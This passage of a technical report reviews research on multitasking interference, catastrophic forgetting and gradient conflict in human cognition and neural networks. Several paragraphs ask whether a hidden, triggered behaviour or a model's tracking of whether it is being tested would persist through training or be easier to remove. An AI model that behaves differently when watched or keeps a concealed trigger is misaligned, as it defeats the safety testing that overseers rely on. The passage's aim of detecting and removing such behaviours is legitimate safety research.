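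Later work mostly suggests that some limit remains. *Virtually no evidence for virtually perfect time-sharing* (2004) reports two experiments that reduced confounds in the earlier studies and found significant interference. Schubert, Liepelt and Strobach trained people for up to 12 days on a similar pair of tasks, judging the size of a circle by hand and the pitch of a tone by voice. According to Carrier Management (2026), performance kept improving, but even tiny changes to the tasks made people slower and less accurate. Schubert concludes that the brain had learned to schedule the steps so that they no longer interfered with each other. The title of *Multi-tasking costs in triple-task performance despite dual-task preparation* suggests that adding a third task can also impair performance, even when people have prepared for two.

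Practice can reduce interference in at least two ways without removing the bottleneck. It may improve how the stages are scheduled, as Schubert thinks, or shorten each stage. In the illustration above, cutting the choice stage from 200 milliseconds to 50 would also cut the longest wait from 200 milliseconds to 50. Near-perfect performance is therefore weak evidence that the tasks have come to use separate parts of the brain.

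In 2015 Garner and Dux looked for such a separation in brain activity. One group practised two tasks together, and a control group practised a visual-spatial task instead. According to the University of Queensland (2015), the patterns of brain activity for the two tasks became more distinct only in the first group. People whose patterns separated more also improved more at multitasking.

This is an independent measure of sharing, which the multiple-resource view had lacked. But because the control group practised something else, we can't tell from the comparison whether practising the same two tasks one at a time would also have separated them. Brain scans also average over many neurons, so more distinct patterns could mean that the tasks had moved to separate neurons (isolation, in this report's terms) or that they used less similar patterns in the same neurons (reduced overlap).

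*Cognitive Capacity Limits Are Remediated by Practice-Induced Plasticity*, a later study of 100 people, attributes at least part of the limit to communication between the putamen, deep in the brain, and the pre-supplementary motor area, on its surface. Both accounts could be right, because overloaded communication and overlapping representations can occur together.

### Control as a remedy for sharing

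Cognitive control is the ability to direct one's thinking towards a current goal, even against habit. Traditional theories attribute the limit on multitasking to control itself, which they compare to the central processor of an old computer that can run only one program at a time. Musslick and colleagues instead attribute the limit to representations that several tasks share. They think control restricts people to one task at a time because running two through the same representation would corrupt both.

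In the classic example, people see the word "green" printed in red ink. Reading is a strong habit, so the word pushes the speech system towards "green" even when the task is to name the ink colour. In network models of this task, extra units provide control by strengthening the colour pathway until it determines the response. These units don't draw on a limited resource. When two tasks need different patterns in the same module, control strengthens one task's pathway and then the other's.

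On this account, the refractory period is strategic. Activity from the tone task lingers briefly in the shared units, and control delays the letter task until that activity fades. *A Mechanistic Account of Constraints on Control-Dependent Processing* uses network models to study this persistence, and finds that the damage from sharing depends on how much the tasks conflict. Two tasks that need the same pattern in a shared module can run together without harm.

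Musslick and Cohen also explain which tasks need the most control. Language representations serve a huge number of tasks, so they create more chances for conflict than, for example, the movements of walking. This fits the common experience that we can talk while walking but can't follow two conversations at once.

They also describe a model of short-term visual memory that connects this theory to superposition. Each item has its own sensory network, but all these networks connect at random to a common layer that keeps the items active after they disappear from view. Two items interfere when their connections reach the same units. The memory limit comes from this overlap, so it can appear even when the common layer isn't short of units.

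The theory is hard to test through behaviour. Even modest sharing can limit multitasking so much that, as Musslick and Cohen say, it looks like a central bottleneck, and response times alone may never show which explanation is right.

### Tasks as lines between inputs and outputs

The theory's most exact form uses graphs, which are points joined by lines called edges. Inputs are points on the left, outputs are points on the right, and each task the network has learned is an edge from an input to an output. For example, a network might have two inputs, the ink colour and the printed word, and two outputs, speech and hand movement.

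Suppose the network has learned to name colours aloud (colour to speech) and to point at the object a word stands for (word to hand). The two edges share no endpoint, so the tasks can run at the same time. In graph theory, a set of edges that share no endpoints is called a matching.

Now the network also learns to read words aloud, which adds an edge from word to speech. This third task makes naming and pointing, which were unrelated, incompatible even when the network isn't asked to read. Pointing activates the word representation and naming opens the speech output, so the new edge carries the word into speech, where it interferes with the name of the colour. Learning a task that links colour to hand instead would cause the same interference at the hand.

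A matching is *induced* if no other edge in the graph joins two of its members. Colour to speech and word to hand form an induced matching until the network learns either of the other tasks, after which they form only an ordinary matching. Petri and colleagues call two tasks structurally dependent if they share an input or output, and functionally dependent if a third task links the input of one to the output of the other. A network's concurrent capacity is the size of its largest induced matching. In the example, it falls from two tasks to one when the network learns to read.

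A network can avoid the leak by learning a second representation of words that only the pointing task uses. In the graph, the node for "word" splits in two, and the reading edge no longer touches the pointing task. Learning this second representation from scratch takes longer than reusing the old one.

Petri and colleagues tested whether the graph predicts how many tasks a trained network can run together. They trained 480 small networks on between 4 and 30 tasks each, one task at a time, and recorded each network's average activity during each task. They counted two tasks as sharing a representation in the hidden or output layer if their activity patterns there had a correlation above 0.8. From these similarities they worked out the dependencies between tasks and the largest set of compatible tasks. The size of that set almost perfectly matched the largest number of tasks the network could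 run together at 90 per cent accuracy, even though the networks had never practised tasks in combination.

### How capacity grows with size

Simulations by Feng and colleagues (2014) suggested that even a large network may not have room for many tasks at once. *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues, 2020) summarises this line of work as finding that modest overlap between tasks can drastically limit how many a network can perform simultaneously, and that this number depends little on the network's size.

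Petri and colleagues explain how this can be true even though the largest induced matching grows in proportion to network size. That matching is the best set of tasks anyone could choose, but in daily life the environment determines which tasks come up, and these usually include some that conflict. The expected number of tasks that can run together therefore grows far more slowly than the network. They also find that capacity is higher when sharing is uneven, with a few heavily shared representations and many lightly shared ones, than when the same amount of sharing is spread evenly.

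Alon, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Multitasking*, prove results about the hardest sets of tasks. They point out that a network can handle its best set of tasks well and still handle other sets badly. For example, one can join two copies of a densely connected network by adding an edge between each input or output in one copy and its counterpart in the other. Half of these added edges form an induced matching, so the best case is excellent, but tasks inside either copy interfere badly.

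Their measure therefore covers every matching. A network has capacity α if every matching of *k* tasks contains an induced matching of at least α*k* of them. For example, the eight corners of a cube can be divided into four inputs and four outputs so that every edge runs from an input to an output. Four edges can be chosen that use every corner once, with any two of them connected by another edge of the cube. Only one of these four tasks can run at a time, so α is at most 1/4, although another choice of edges lets two tasks run together.

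The main theorem concerns networks with *n* inputs and *n* outputs in which every input connects to *d* outputs and every output to *d* inputs. In any such network, there is a set of *n* tasks, each with its own input and output, of which at most 9*n*/√*d* can run together. With 10,000 inputs and *d* = 900, the bound is 3,000 tasks out of 10,000. With *d* = 8,100, it is 1,000. As a fraction of *n*, the bound depends only on *d*, the number of tasks that use each representation, so adding inputs and outputs without changing *d* doesn't raise it.

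The theorem is uninformative when *d* is 81 or less, because the bound is then at least *n*. It also concerns the worst set of tasks, which may never come up. For small sets, Alon and colleagues construct networks in which half the tasks in any sufficiently small matching can run together. Networks with uneven connections can also do better than the theorem's even ones, as long as the average number of connections grows very slowly with *n*.

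Feng and colleagues had studied dense networks, in which *d* grows in proportion to *n*. Alon and colleagues prove that in these networks, at most on the order of √*n* tasks from the hardest set of *n* can run together, so making the network four times as large only doubles this limit.

Adding layers doesn't help. In a network with *r* layers of points, a task is a path from the first layer to the last, and the bound on the fraction becomes proportional to *r*/*d*^(1−1/*r*). This gives 2/√*d* for two layers and 3/*d*^(2/3) for three, which is smaller once *d* is large. More layers create more places where two paths can touch. It is an open question whether every further layer makes interference worse.

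### Learning quickly or working in parallel

The usual explanation for sharing, despite its large drawbacks, is that transfer between tasks speeds up learning, and that a network only has to connect an existing representation to a new output to learn a new task.

Ravi and colleagues describe two extreme designs. In a *minimal basis set*, all tasks with the same input share one hidden representation. In a *tensor product*, each task has its own hidden representation, and only this design can run several tasks at once without interference. With four inputs and four outputs there are 16 possible tasks, so a minimal basis set needs 4 hidden representations and a tensor product needs 16.

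Earlier experiments had found this trade-off in shallow networks with artificial tasks. Ravi and colleagues tested it in a deep convolutional network, a type common in image recognition. They used the simulated drone's four tasks, at most two of which can run together. The drone flew over an ocean with whales, dolphins, orcas and boats.

One experiment fixed the percentage of hidden units that the tasks shared. More overlap made learning faster and multitasking worse. The network whose tasks were assigned separate units still made some errors when multitasking, so the separation did not remove all interference.

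The other experiment let training determine how the network arranged its tasks. The network began with heavily shared units, and the researchers varied how often it had to do two tasks at once during training, from never to 90 per cent of the time. More multitask training made learning slower and the tasks' representations less alike, especially in the later layers. When a network does two tasks together, interference between them causes errors, and training changes the weights to reduce those errors. Training on one task at a time produces no such errors, so it doesn't push the network to separate the tasks.

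This matches the pattern Garner and Dux found in people who practised two tasks together. The reverse effect also has some support in people. *Stimulating prefrontal cortex facilitates training transfer by increasing representational overlap* links greater overlap between tasks to better transfer of training between them.

Sagiv and colleagues calculate when separate representations are worth the slower learning. An agent faces a varying number of tasks, α, on each trial and earns 1 for each task it gets right. With separate representations it does all of them together. With shared ones it does them in sequence, and the delay reduces its reward by *C* on the second task, 2*C* on the third and so on. Perfect performance in sequence therefore earns α − *C*α(α − 1)/2 instead of α.

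Let *S*_B be the sum, over all trials, of the probability of success with shared representations, with later trials counting for less if the agent is impatient. Let *S*_T be the same sum for separate representations. Because separate ones take longer to learn, *S*_T is smaller. The two strategies earn the same in total when

(E[α] − *C* E[α(α − 1)]/2) × *S*_B = E[α] × *S*_T,

where E means the average over trials. Solving for *C* gives the break-even cost:

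*C* = 2 E[α] (1 − *S*_T/*S*_B) / E[α(α − 1)].

Separation earns more reward above this cost. In the paper's main example, the agent faces a single task on 70 per cent of trials, and two, three or four tasks on 10 per cent each. E[α] is then 1.6 and E[α(α − 1)] is 2, so the break-even cost is 1.6 × (1 − *S*_T/*S*_B). If separate representations take twice as long to learn and the agent is mildly impatient, *S*_T/*S*_B is about 0.53 over 1,000 trials and the break-even cost is about 0.75. Separation then earns more only if delay removes more than about three quarters of the reward for the second task. For a perfectly patient agent, the ratio is about 0.75 and the break-even cost is 0.4.

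The calculation makes it plausible that sharing is often the sensible choice, even for a brain with billions of neurons, but it doesn't show that brains make this choice. Sagiv and colleagues assumed the shapes of the learning curves. Their agent also learns each strategy from scratch, whereas learning a task with shared representations might give separate ones a head start. Musslick and Cohen suggest that skills do progress from shared to separate representations. A learner driver relies on shared representations and needs cognitive control, but long practice gradually builds separate ones, until the driver can hold a conversation while driving.

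### What carries over to language models

The timing results don't carry over directly to language models. A language model takes about the same time for each pass from input to output, whatever the task, so interference within a pass would appear as errors rather than delay. Whether human choice has a structural bottleneck also has little bearing on language models, because they work so differently.

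The theory of sharing is more general, but the limit it describes applies to what a network can do with a single set of activations. Ravi and colleagues note that running several copies of a network avoids the limit but takes more memory and computation. Language models do something similar. Most are transformers, which apply the same weights at every position in a text but keep separate activations for each position. A company can serve thousands of users with one set of weights, and their requests don't interfere. Within a conversation, a model can also answer one question and then the next. Concurrent capacity becomes a constraint when a model has to do several things at the same position in the same pass.

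The binding problem from vision research is a useful guide here. Musslick and Cohen give the example of a picture of a red car and a grey house. If both objects use the same set of colour features, "red" and "grey" are both active, and the features don't show which colour belongs to which object. A visual system can attend to one object at a time, which corresponds to control in the case of tasks. It can also learn a dedicated representation for a combination, as people seem to do for familiar faces, which corresponds to separation. A language model can also keep facts about the car and the house at different positions, but it must still combine them correctly when a later word depends on both.

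The graph results need more caution because they treat each point as holding only one pattern at a time. A layer with thousands of dimensions can hold many sparse features in superposition, with a little leakage between them. Interference in a language model is therefore probably a matter of degree, and counting induced matchings could greatly underestimate how many tasks the model can do at once. Language tasks also rarely have the clearly separate inputs and outputs of the examples. Translation and summarising both read and write text, so they would be the same edge in the simplest graph.

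The result about training regimes looks more useful. A model's training text mostly calls for one task at a time, and the model loses little by writing answers one after another. Both conditions favour shared representations. But predicting a single word can require grammar, facts and tone at once, and where those computations interfere, the resulting errors create pressure during training to separate them.

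This suggests that it matters when an unwanted behaviour runs. If a model learned to keep track of whether a conversation looked like a test while it was writing code, the two tasks would have to run together. If they interfered with each other, the resulting errors would push training to separate them, which could make the unwanted one easier to remove without damaging the other. A behaviour that replaces ordinary work when a trigger appears would create no such conflict, so it could keep using the same parts of the network. Nobody can tell from the human data or the drone whether this is true. Researchers could test it by training one copy of a model to perform a behaviour alongside ordinary tasks and another copy to perform the same behaviour alone, then removing the behaviour from both and comparing how much ordinary ability each loses.

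## Training experiments on how one task damages another

Two tasks can damage each other even if they never run at the same time, because learning one changes weights that the other depends on. A network with a single unit is enough to show how this happens.

### One unit and two inputs

Suppose the unit's output is simply the weighted sum of its inputs, the dot product *w* · *x*. Task A wants a certain output for the input *x*_A, and task B wants a certain output for *x*_B. Let *e* be the error on task B, meaning the wanted output minus the actual one. If the loss is half the squared error, a training step on task B with learning rate η adds η*e* times *x*_B to the weights. The output on task A therefore changes by

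η · *e* · (*x*_A · *x*_B).

When the two inputs are perpendicular, their dot product is zero and learning B does not harm A, even if both tasks use every weight.

For example, let *x*_A and the starting weights both be (0.8, 0.6), so that the output on task A is 1, which is its target. The target for task B is −1. The table shows the output on task A for three values of *x*_B, with η = 0.5.

| Input for task B | Dot product with *x*_A | Output on A after one step on B | Output on A once B is learned |
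|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, −0.8) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 | 0.09 | −0.81 |

In the bottom row, tasks A and B have nearly the same inputs but opposite target outputs, so learning B almost reverses the network's answer on A.

In all three rows, some setting of the unit's weights solves both tasks. In the middle row, those weights are (0, 1.67). Training on B alone doesn't reach them, because it can only move the weights along the direction of *x*_B, but alternating between the tasks does. If training finishes each task before switching, the error on the task not being trained is 0.36 after the first switch, 0.10 after the second and 0.03 after the third. In the bottom row, each switch removes only about 6 per cent of the error, so it takes more than forty switches to bring the error below 0.1.

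The gradient measure of interference from Riemer and colleagues misses this damage at the start, because task A begins with no error, so its gradient and the dot product with B's gradient are both zero. The measure is more useful when the model can still improve on both tasks. *Mitigating Task Objective Conflicts for Continual Learning in Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) tests it in a large model that both interprets and generates images. The paper uses the gradients to predict how a training step on generating images would change the loss on interpreting them, and the predictions correlated at 0.84 with the observed changes.

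### Arithmetic facts and word lists

McCloskey and Cohen showed in 1989 that new learning can completely disrupt old learning in a network. Researchers had long known about this effect, but many thought it was mild. McCloskey and Cohen trained an ordinary network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a one, such as 1 + 9 and 9 + 1. Once it had learned them all, they trained it on the 17 sums that include a two.

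French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that within five rounds of practice on the twos, the network's accuracy on the ones fell from 100 per cent to 20 per cent. After five more rounds it was 1 per cent, and by the fifteenth round it was zero. At first, the network got worse even at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belong to both sets.

McCloskey and Cohen also repeated, with a network, an experiment that Barnes and Underwood had run on people in 1959. The volunteers learned pairs made of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the old adjectives gradually, and could still recall more than half of them when they had mastered the new ones. The network lost almost all of the old list before it got a single answer right on the new one, even though it had an extra input that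 indicated which list to use.

The word lists resemble the bottom row of the table because their inputs are nearly identical but their correct outputs differ. The experiment also confirms that forgetting need not come from a lack of capacity, since the network learned both lists when McCloskey and Cohen trained it on them together. When they trained it on one list after the other, it forgot the first, and adding hidden units, changing the learning rate, freezing some of the weights and training longer on the old list all failed to solve the problem.

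Adding one and adding two conflict only in a network that memorises each answer as a separate pattern. Ruiz-Garcia (2021), in *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer*, built a network that could learn the actual procedure for adding binary numbers, and trained it in McCloskey and Cohen's setting. The network didn't forget, and as training went on it got better at sums it had never seen. So the same two tasks can interfere badly in one network and help each other in another, depending on whether the network learns a computation that serves both.

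### Less overlap or mixed practice

French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, blamed forgetting on the overlap between hidden activations. He measured the overlap of two patterns by averaging the smaller of the two activations at each unit. For the patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0, 1, 0.2), this gives (0.2 + 0 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.3.

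His remedy, activation sharpening, makes each input rely on a few strongly active units. At every step, the method picks the *k* most active hidden units and moves each a fraction α of the way towards 1. It reduces all the others by the same fraction, then adjusts the incoming weights to make the new pattern more likely next time. With α = 0.2, an activation of 0.6 becomes 0.68 if its unit is chosen and 0.48 if it isn't. As in the one-unit example, this protects old knowledge because the change to a weight is proportional to the activation that feeds it, so a nearly inactive unit's outgoing weights hardly change.

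French tested how new learning damages old learning in a network with eight hidden units. The network learned eleven associations, then a new one, and he counted how many training cycles it needed to relearn one of the original eleven.

| Units sharpened | Average cycles to relearn |
|---|---|
| 0 | 330 |
| 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 53 |
| 3 | 175 |
| 4 | 326 |
| 5 | 346 |

His rule of thumb is to sharpen just enough units for every input to have its own combination, which also gives two. The network had to store about a dozen associations, and its eight units allow only eight combinations if one is sharpened at a time, but 28 if two are.

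French expected that reducing the overlap between activations would make a network worse at handling new inputs, because a network generalises by treating similar inputs similarly, which requires their activations to overlap. His later review confirms that sparse codes made networks generalise worse, and adds that sharpening worked only when there weren't too many patterns to learn. Ravi and colleagues later found a similar trade-off in the simulated drone's network.

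McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) kept the overlap and changed the order of practice. They took a network that had learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a robin can fly, and taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but can't fly. When they trained it on the penguin facts alone, it learned them quickly but started treating other animals, and to some extent plants, as swimmers that couldn't fly. When they mixed the penguin facts with continued practice on everything else, the network learned them much more slowly, but with very little damage to what it already knew.

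They argued that this explains why the brain has two memory systems. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns what many experiences have in common, which it can do only by making small changes in response to a varied mixture of them. This is too slow for learning a single new fact, so the hippocampus, deeper in the brain, stores the fact quickly in a separate place and then replays it to the neocortex over time, interleaved with other experiences.

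French's review recounts an experiment in rats that fits part of this argument. The rats learned to expect food 40 seconds after a trial began, then 8 seconds, then 40 again. They were no faster at learning the 40-second interval the second time, as if the 8-second training had wiped it out. Rats that had learned both intervals in mixed practice could later switch between them rapidly. They evidently retained something that rats trained on the intervals in sequence did not, though behaviour alone can't show which weights changed.

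Mixed practice requires the old examples, which may no longer be available. In 1995 Robins got round this by feeding random inputs to the trained network, recording its outputs and mixing these input–output pairs into the new training. The pairs worked less well than real old examples, but they greatly reduced forgetting. The method preserves whatever the network already does, so it would also help preserve an unwanted task.

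Earlier training can also protect a network from forgetting. McRae and Hetherington found that catastrophic interference disappeared when they first trained a network on a random sample from a highly regular domain. A new example from such a domain resembles those the network has already learned, so learning it requires little change. Language models have had an enormous amount of such training before any later training begins, which is a reason not to expect them to forget as completely as the network with the 17 sums.

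### What happens to the features

Accuracy scores show that a network has forgotten a task, but not what changed inside it. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes forgetting as a change to the vectors that represent features. Later training can rotate or scale a feature's vector, changing its direction or length. Either change can cause forgetting in two different ways.

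One is *readout misalignment*. Suppose two features have perpendicular vectors, and later layers read each one along its own direction. Training on another task then rotates both vectors by 60 degrees. They are still perpendicular, so the layer represents them as cleanly as before, but the old readout for one feature now picks up half of that feature's signal plus 87 per cent of the other's. Rotating the readouts by the same 60 degrees restores both signals.

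The other is a loss of capacity, which is the share of a dimension that a feature has to itself. A feature loses capacity if its vector rotates towards another feature's, or if it *fades*, meaning that its vector gets shorter than those it overlaps with. For example, two vectors of length 1 at 60 degrees to each other have a capacity of 0.8 each. If one shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.5, while the other's rises to 0.94. A feature that overlaps with nothing keeps its full capacity as it fades, until it vanishes.

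Masip and colleagues say that later layers can't recover lost capacity. This is strictly true if a feature has vanished, and it generally holds for linear readouts when a layer has more features than dimensions. But if only two features overlap in two dimensions, a readout perpendicular to one can still isolate the other, though it has to amplify a weaker signal along with any noise. The distinction between repairable and unrepairable damage is therefore useful, but less sharp than it sounds.

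To work out when each kind of damage occurs, they analyse a small model in which a readout *w* predicts a task's answers from the features. On average, a training step on task B changes the vector of feature *i* by

Δφᵢ = η (βᵢ − Σⱼ γⱼ*c*ᵢⱼ) *w*.

βᵢ measures how well feature *i* predicts B's answers, γⱼ is how strongly the readout currently relies on feature *j*, and *c*ᵢⱼ is large if features *i* and *j* are often active together. As in the one-unit example, the bracket is a kind of error. It is what feature *i* should contribute minus what the readout already extracts when *i* is active.

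The best case for task A is a feature *i* that is never active during task B, because βᵢ and every *c*ᵢⱼ are then zero and the feature's vector doesn't change. The worst case is a feature that is active in both tasks but indicates opposite answers. Moderately similar tasks should therefore interfere with each other more than tasks that are nearly identical or have nothing in common, and Masip and colleagues cite several earlier experiments that found this pattern.

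In the simulations, networks learned five tasks in sequence. Forgetting was worst when all the features were active in every task but each task needed only its own features. It increased when more readouts used the same layer, because fewer directions remained in which no readout disturbed the features. It also increased with depth, and in deep networks it affected even tasks with entirely separate features. The features of these tasks grew longer during later training, so the old readouts received too strong a signal.

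Masip and colleagues then studied a more realistic network, a vision transformer that learned five tasks in turn, each of which was to sort small photographs of two kinds of object. They tracked its features with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one shared list of features for several versions of a model. The important features of earlier tasks mostly got shorter as the network learned later ones, while their overlap hardly changed.

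They also tried to repair each old task by building a new readout from the current vectors of its most important features, which should restore accuracy if misalignment was the only problem. This worked for the first task, which shared features with the second, but barely helped the others. They conclude that fading caused most of the damage. The failed repairs don't prove that the information was lost, because a different readout might still have found it, and the crosscoder's features only approximate the network's own.

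Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues asked whether features in superposition are more likely to fade (*Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, 2026). They generated data from known features and trained a network to classify it. One layer of the network had fewer dimensions than the number of features in each task. The network learned the tasks one at a time, each with different features, and training included some examples from earlier tasks. They measured each feature's strength, meaning the length of its vector, and how much the other features overlapped with it. They then fitted an equation for how fast strength changes.

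Weak features that overlapped heavily with others lost strength fastest, especially soon after the network first learned them. Strong features mostly kept their strength, however much they overlapped. Rarely active features overlapped more, as the toy models of superposition predict, but weren't necessarily forgotten. French's claim that interference is directly proportional to overlap is too simple, at least in this setting. The exact terms of the fitted equation varied between runs, though the broad pattern was stable. Strength is only a stand-in for performance, and Wasilewski and colleagues didn't establish how closely a loss of strength matches a loss of accuracy.

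These results suggest that further training on useful tasks is most likely to remove an unwanted behaviour that is already weak. Data without the trigger does little to change the trigger's feature directly, but changes in other layers may still disturb it, and weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would slowly weaken it. Together, these effects might erase a weak, crowded feature but leave a strong one in place.

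### Tasks trained together

Developers usually mix tasks during training, which avoids most catastrophic forgetting, but the tasks can still pull the weights in different directions. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls two gradients conflicting if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, so that their dot product is negative.

Suppose task 1 has the gradient (10, 0) and task 2 has (−1, 1). Their dot product is −10. Ordinary training adds them to get (9, 1) and takes a small step in the opposite direction, −η(9, 1). To a first approximation, this lowers the loss on task 1 by 90η and raises the loss on task 2 by 8η, because task 1's larger gradient dominates the sum.

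Yu and colleagues' method, PCGrad, removes the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them. If **g**₁ and **g**₂ conflict, it replaces **g**₁ with

**g**₁ − (**g**₁ · **g**₂ / |**g**₂|²) **g**₂,

which is the part of **g**₁ perpendicular to **g**₂, and treats **g**₂ in the same way. In the example, the gradients become (5, 5) and (0, 1), which add up to (5, 6). A small step now lowers the loss on task 1 by 50η and the loss on task 2 by η, so both improve.

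However, the total loss falls by only 51η, compared with 82η under ordinary training. For a small enough step, following the plain sum of the gradients always lowers the summed loss fastest, so conflict alone is no reason to change it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that conflict does harm when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves steeply. A step of realistic size then helps the dominant task less, and damages the other more, than the gradients predict. They call this combination the "tragic triad".

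In their experiments on a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, PCGrad learned all ten tasks in the smaller set and about 70 per cent of the fifty in the larger one, while ordinary joint training learned fewer than half in either. On twenty image-sorting tasks, one network trained with PCGrad reached 71 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.7 per cent for separate networks.

Two years later, *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) found that neither PCGrad nor any of several similar methods consistently beat simply adding up the losses. The researchers compared the methods on three image benchmarks and the same robot-arm tasks. They gave every method the standard techniques for training on a single task, such as penalising large weights and, for the robot arm, rescaling the rewards. On the fifty robot-arm tasks, PCGrad's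 average was slightly higher than the plain sum's, but not significantly so, and PCGrad took more than a week to train, compared with about 15 hours for the plain sum.

Kurin and colleagues think the specialised methods worked as regularisers, which keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. When they removed the other safeguards against this, most methods, including the plain sum, quickly drove the training loss on every task close to its minimum. Conflicting gradients evidently hadn't prevented the network from finding weights that suited all forty tasks in that benchmark. The difficulty was doing well on new images. In another test, a method that randomly drops parts of the gradient where tasks disagree worked about as well when it dropped parts at random regardless of disagreement.

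*Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for language and vision tasks, using a weighted sum of the losses. It attributes some of the earlier results to poorly tuned baselines. The weights still have to be chosen, and in *AutoScale*, Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) find that good weights tend to make the tasks' gradients similar in size. This fits Yu and colleagues' account of one task dominating another, even if conflict by itself matters less than they thought.

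*Resolving Token-Space Gradient Conflicts* (2025) still describes the role of conflicting gradients as debated. It also reports that giving tasks their own copies of conflicting parameters made transformers overfit, so isolating tasks can do more harm than the conflict it removes.

The amount of conflict may depend on the type of training. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) compares two ways of adapting a language model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers someone else has written. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and learns from their scores. The paper finds that different tasks' gradients are nearly perpendicular in reinforcement learning and interfere much more in supervised fine-tuning. This is partly because the reinforcement method compares the model's answers with one another, so much of what the tasks' gradients have in common cancels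 out.

The plain sum works well even with tasks still entangled, so developers have no commercial reason to separate them. This may be the most relevant result for someone looking for an unwanted behaviour. If conflict between tasks badly hurt performance, developers would have a reason to separate them, and that might also make hidden behaviours easier to isolate.

### Facts, mixtures and languages

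Language models learn from a mixture of sources that compete for parameters and training time. A model may have too few parameters to store everything, or it may have enough parameters but see some of the material too rarely to learn it. Both problems produce similarly low scores, but a larger model fixes the first and more exposure to the material fixes the second.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured the effects of model size and training exposure separately. They trained models on biographies of invented people, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained. When the models saw each fact about 1,000 times, they stored about 2 bits per parameter, over a wide range of sizes and designs. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. If each biography contained 50 bits, a model with 10 million parameters could therefore store about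 400,000 biographies after the longer training and 200,000 after the shorter training, with the difference due only to exposure.

They then made seven eighths of the training text low-value data: biographies of so many other people that each biography appeared too rarely to be worth learning. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models stored about 20 times less useful knowledge than without the low-value text. More exposures recovered most of the loss. So did a label at the start of each useful text, such as a website's name, which allowed training to favour the useful source. A label adds no parameters, so a shortage of parameters can't fully explain the loss. Highly repetitive low-value text didn't cause this loss, presumably because the models learned it quickly and it then changed them little.

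Changing the data mixture can also have an abrupt effect. Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When the biographies were below a certain share of the mixture, a model memorised almost none of them, even with extensive training. Above that share, it quickly memorised more. Likewise, when the mixture was fixed, models below a critical size learned very few biographies, while larger ones learned most of them.

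Gu and colleagues compare this to packing a knapsack. A model with limited capacity does best to use it where it lowers the total loss most, so the model learns web text rather than rare biographies until the biographies' share of the training mixture, or the model, is large enough. For the same reason, a feature gets no capacity when its marginal benefit is too low. Training longer on the same mixture of biographies and web text doesn't help much, so the limit behaves like a shortage of parameters, although the model has plenty of parameters for the biographies alone.

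Safety tests that use small models may therefore miss an unwanted behaviour that depends on facts making up a tiny share of the training text. A small model may show no trace of the behaviour, while a larger one trained on the same text may learn it thoroughly. However, Gu and colleagues studied memorised facts, and a behaviour that builds on common features may appear more gradually.

Adding languages to a model of fixed size often improves its performance on languages with little text, because it can apply what it learns from related languages. Past a certain point, adding more makes it worse at the others, which researchers call the curse of multilinguality. If the amount of training is also fixed, each added language leaves less text for the rest, so the drop could come from too little model capacity or too little training text.

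*ATLAS* (Longpre et al., 2025) separated the two by varying model size, the amount of text and the number of languages across 774 training runs. It estimates that a developer who doubles the number of languages can keep the same quality with about 1.18 times the parameters and 1.66 times the total text, which gives each language 83 per cent as much text as before. If the languages shared nothing, each would need as much text as before and the model would need about twice the parameters. The languages must therefore be sharing a good deal, though the model still has to grow.

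### When a task fails but its mechanism survives

Nearly all these experiments measure forgetting by testing whether the network still gives the right answers. McCloskey and Cohen's network scored zero on the ones addition problems, but that doesn't show the knowledge was gone. In the example where the two features rotated together, the old readouts would fail badly even though the layer still represented both features perfectly.

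Hetherington and Seidenberg proposed measuring how quickly a network relearns what it seems to have forgotten, an idea taken from Ebbinghaus's nineteenth-century work on human memory. According to French's review, they found that networks that no longer gave any correct answers on the old material could often relearn it very quickly, though later work found cases of deep forgetting.

*Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) studies relearning over a longer period by training a network on a series of visual tasks and retraining it on the old ones each time a new one is added. Accuracy on an old task dropped whenever training moved on, but each round of retraining took less effort than the last, and by the final few rounds the network hardly forgot the first task. Testing only after the second task would have shown severe forgetting and suggested that it would persist.

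Fast relearning may mean that the old mechanism survived, or that the network has become good at learning tasks of that kind. In the same experiment, the network also learned new tasks faster as it gained experience, from the third task onwards. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher can compare how long the network takes to relearn the old task with how long it takes to learn a similar task it has never seen. The same comparison is needed when a model stops showing an unwanted behaviour, because the score is the same whether the mechanism is gone or only its readout is broken.

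## What small multitask networks look like inside

Researchers can look inside a small network instead of relying on test scores. They choose the tasks, know every weight, and can switch off each part in turn to see which tasks fail.

### What and where

Primate brains identify objects along one pathway and locate them along another. Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn (1989), in *Why are “What” and “Where” Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?*, used small networks to study the possible benefits of such a split. The input was a 5 × 5 grid showing one of nine shapes in one of nine positions, for 81 images in total. Nine output units indicated the shape and another nine indicated its position. In some networks every hidden unit fed all the outputs, while in others some hidden units fed only the shape outputs and the rest only the position outputs.

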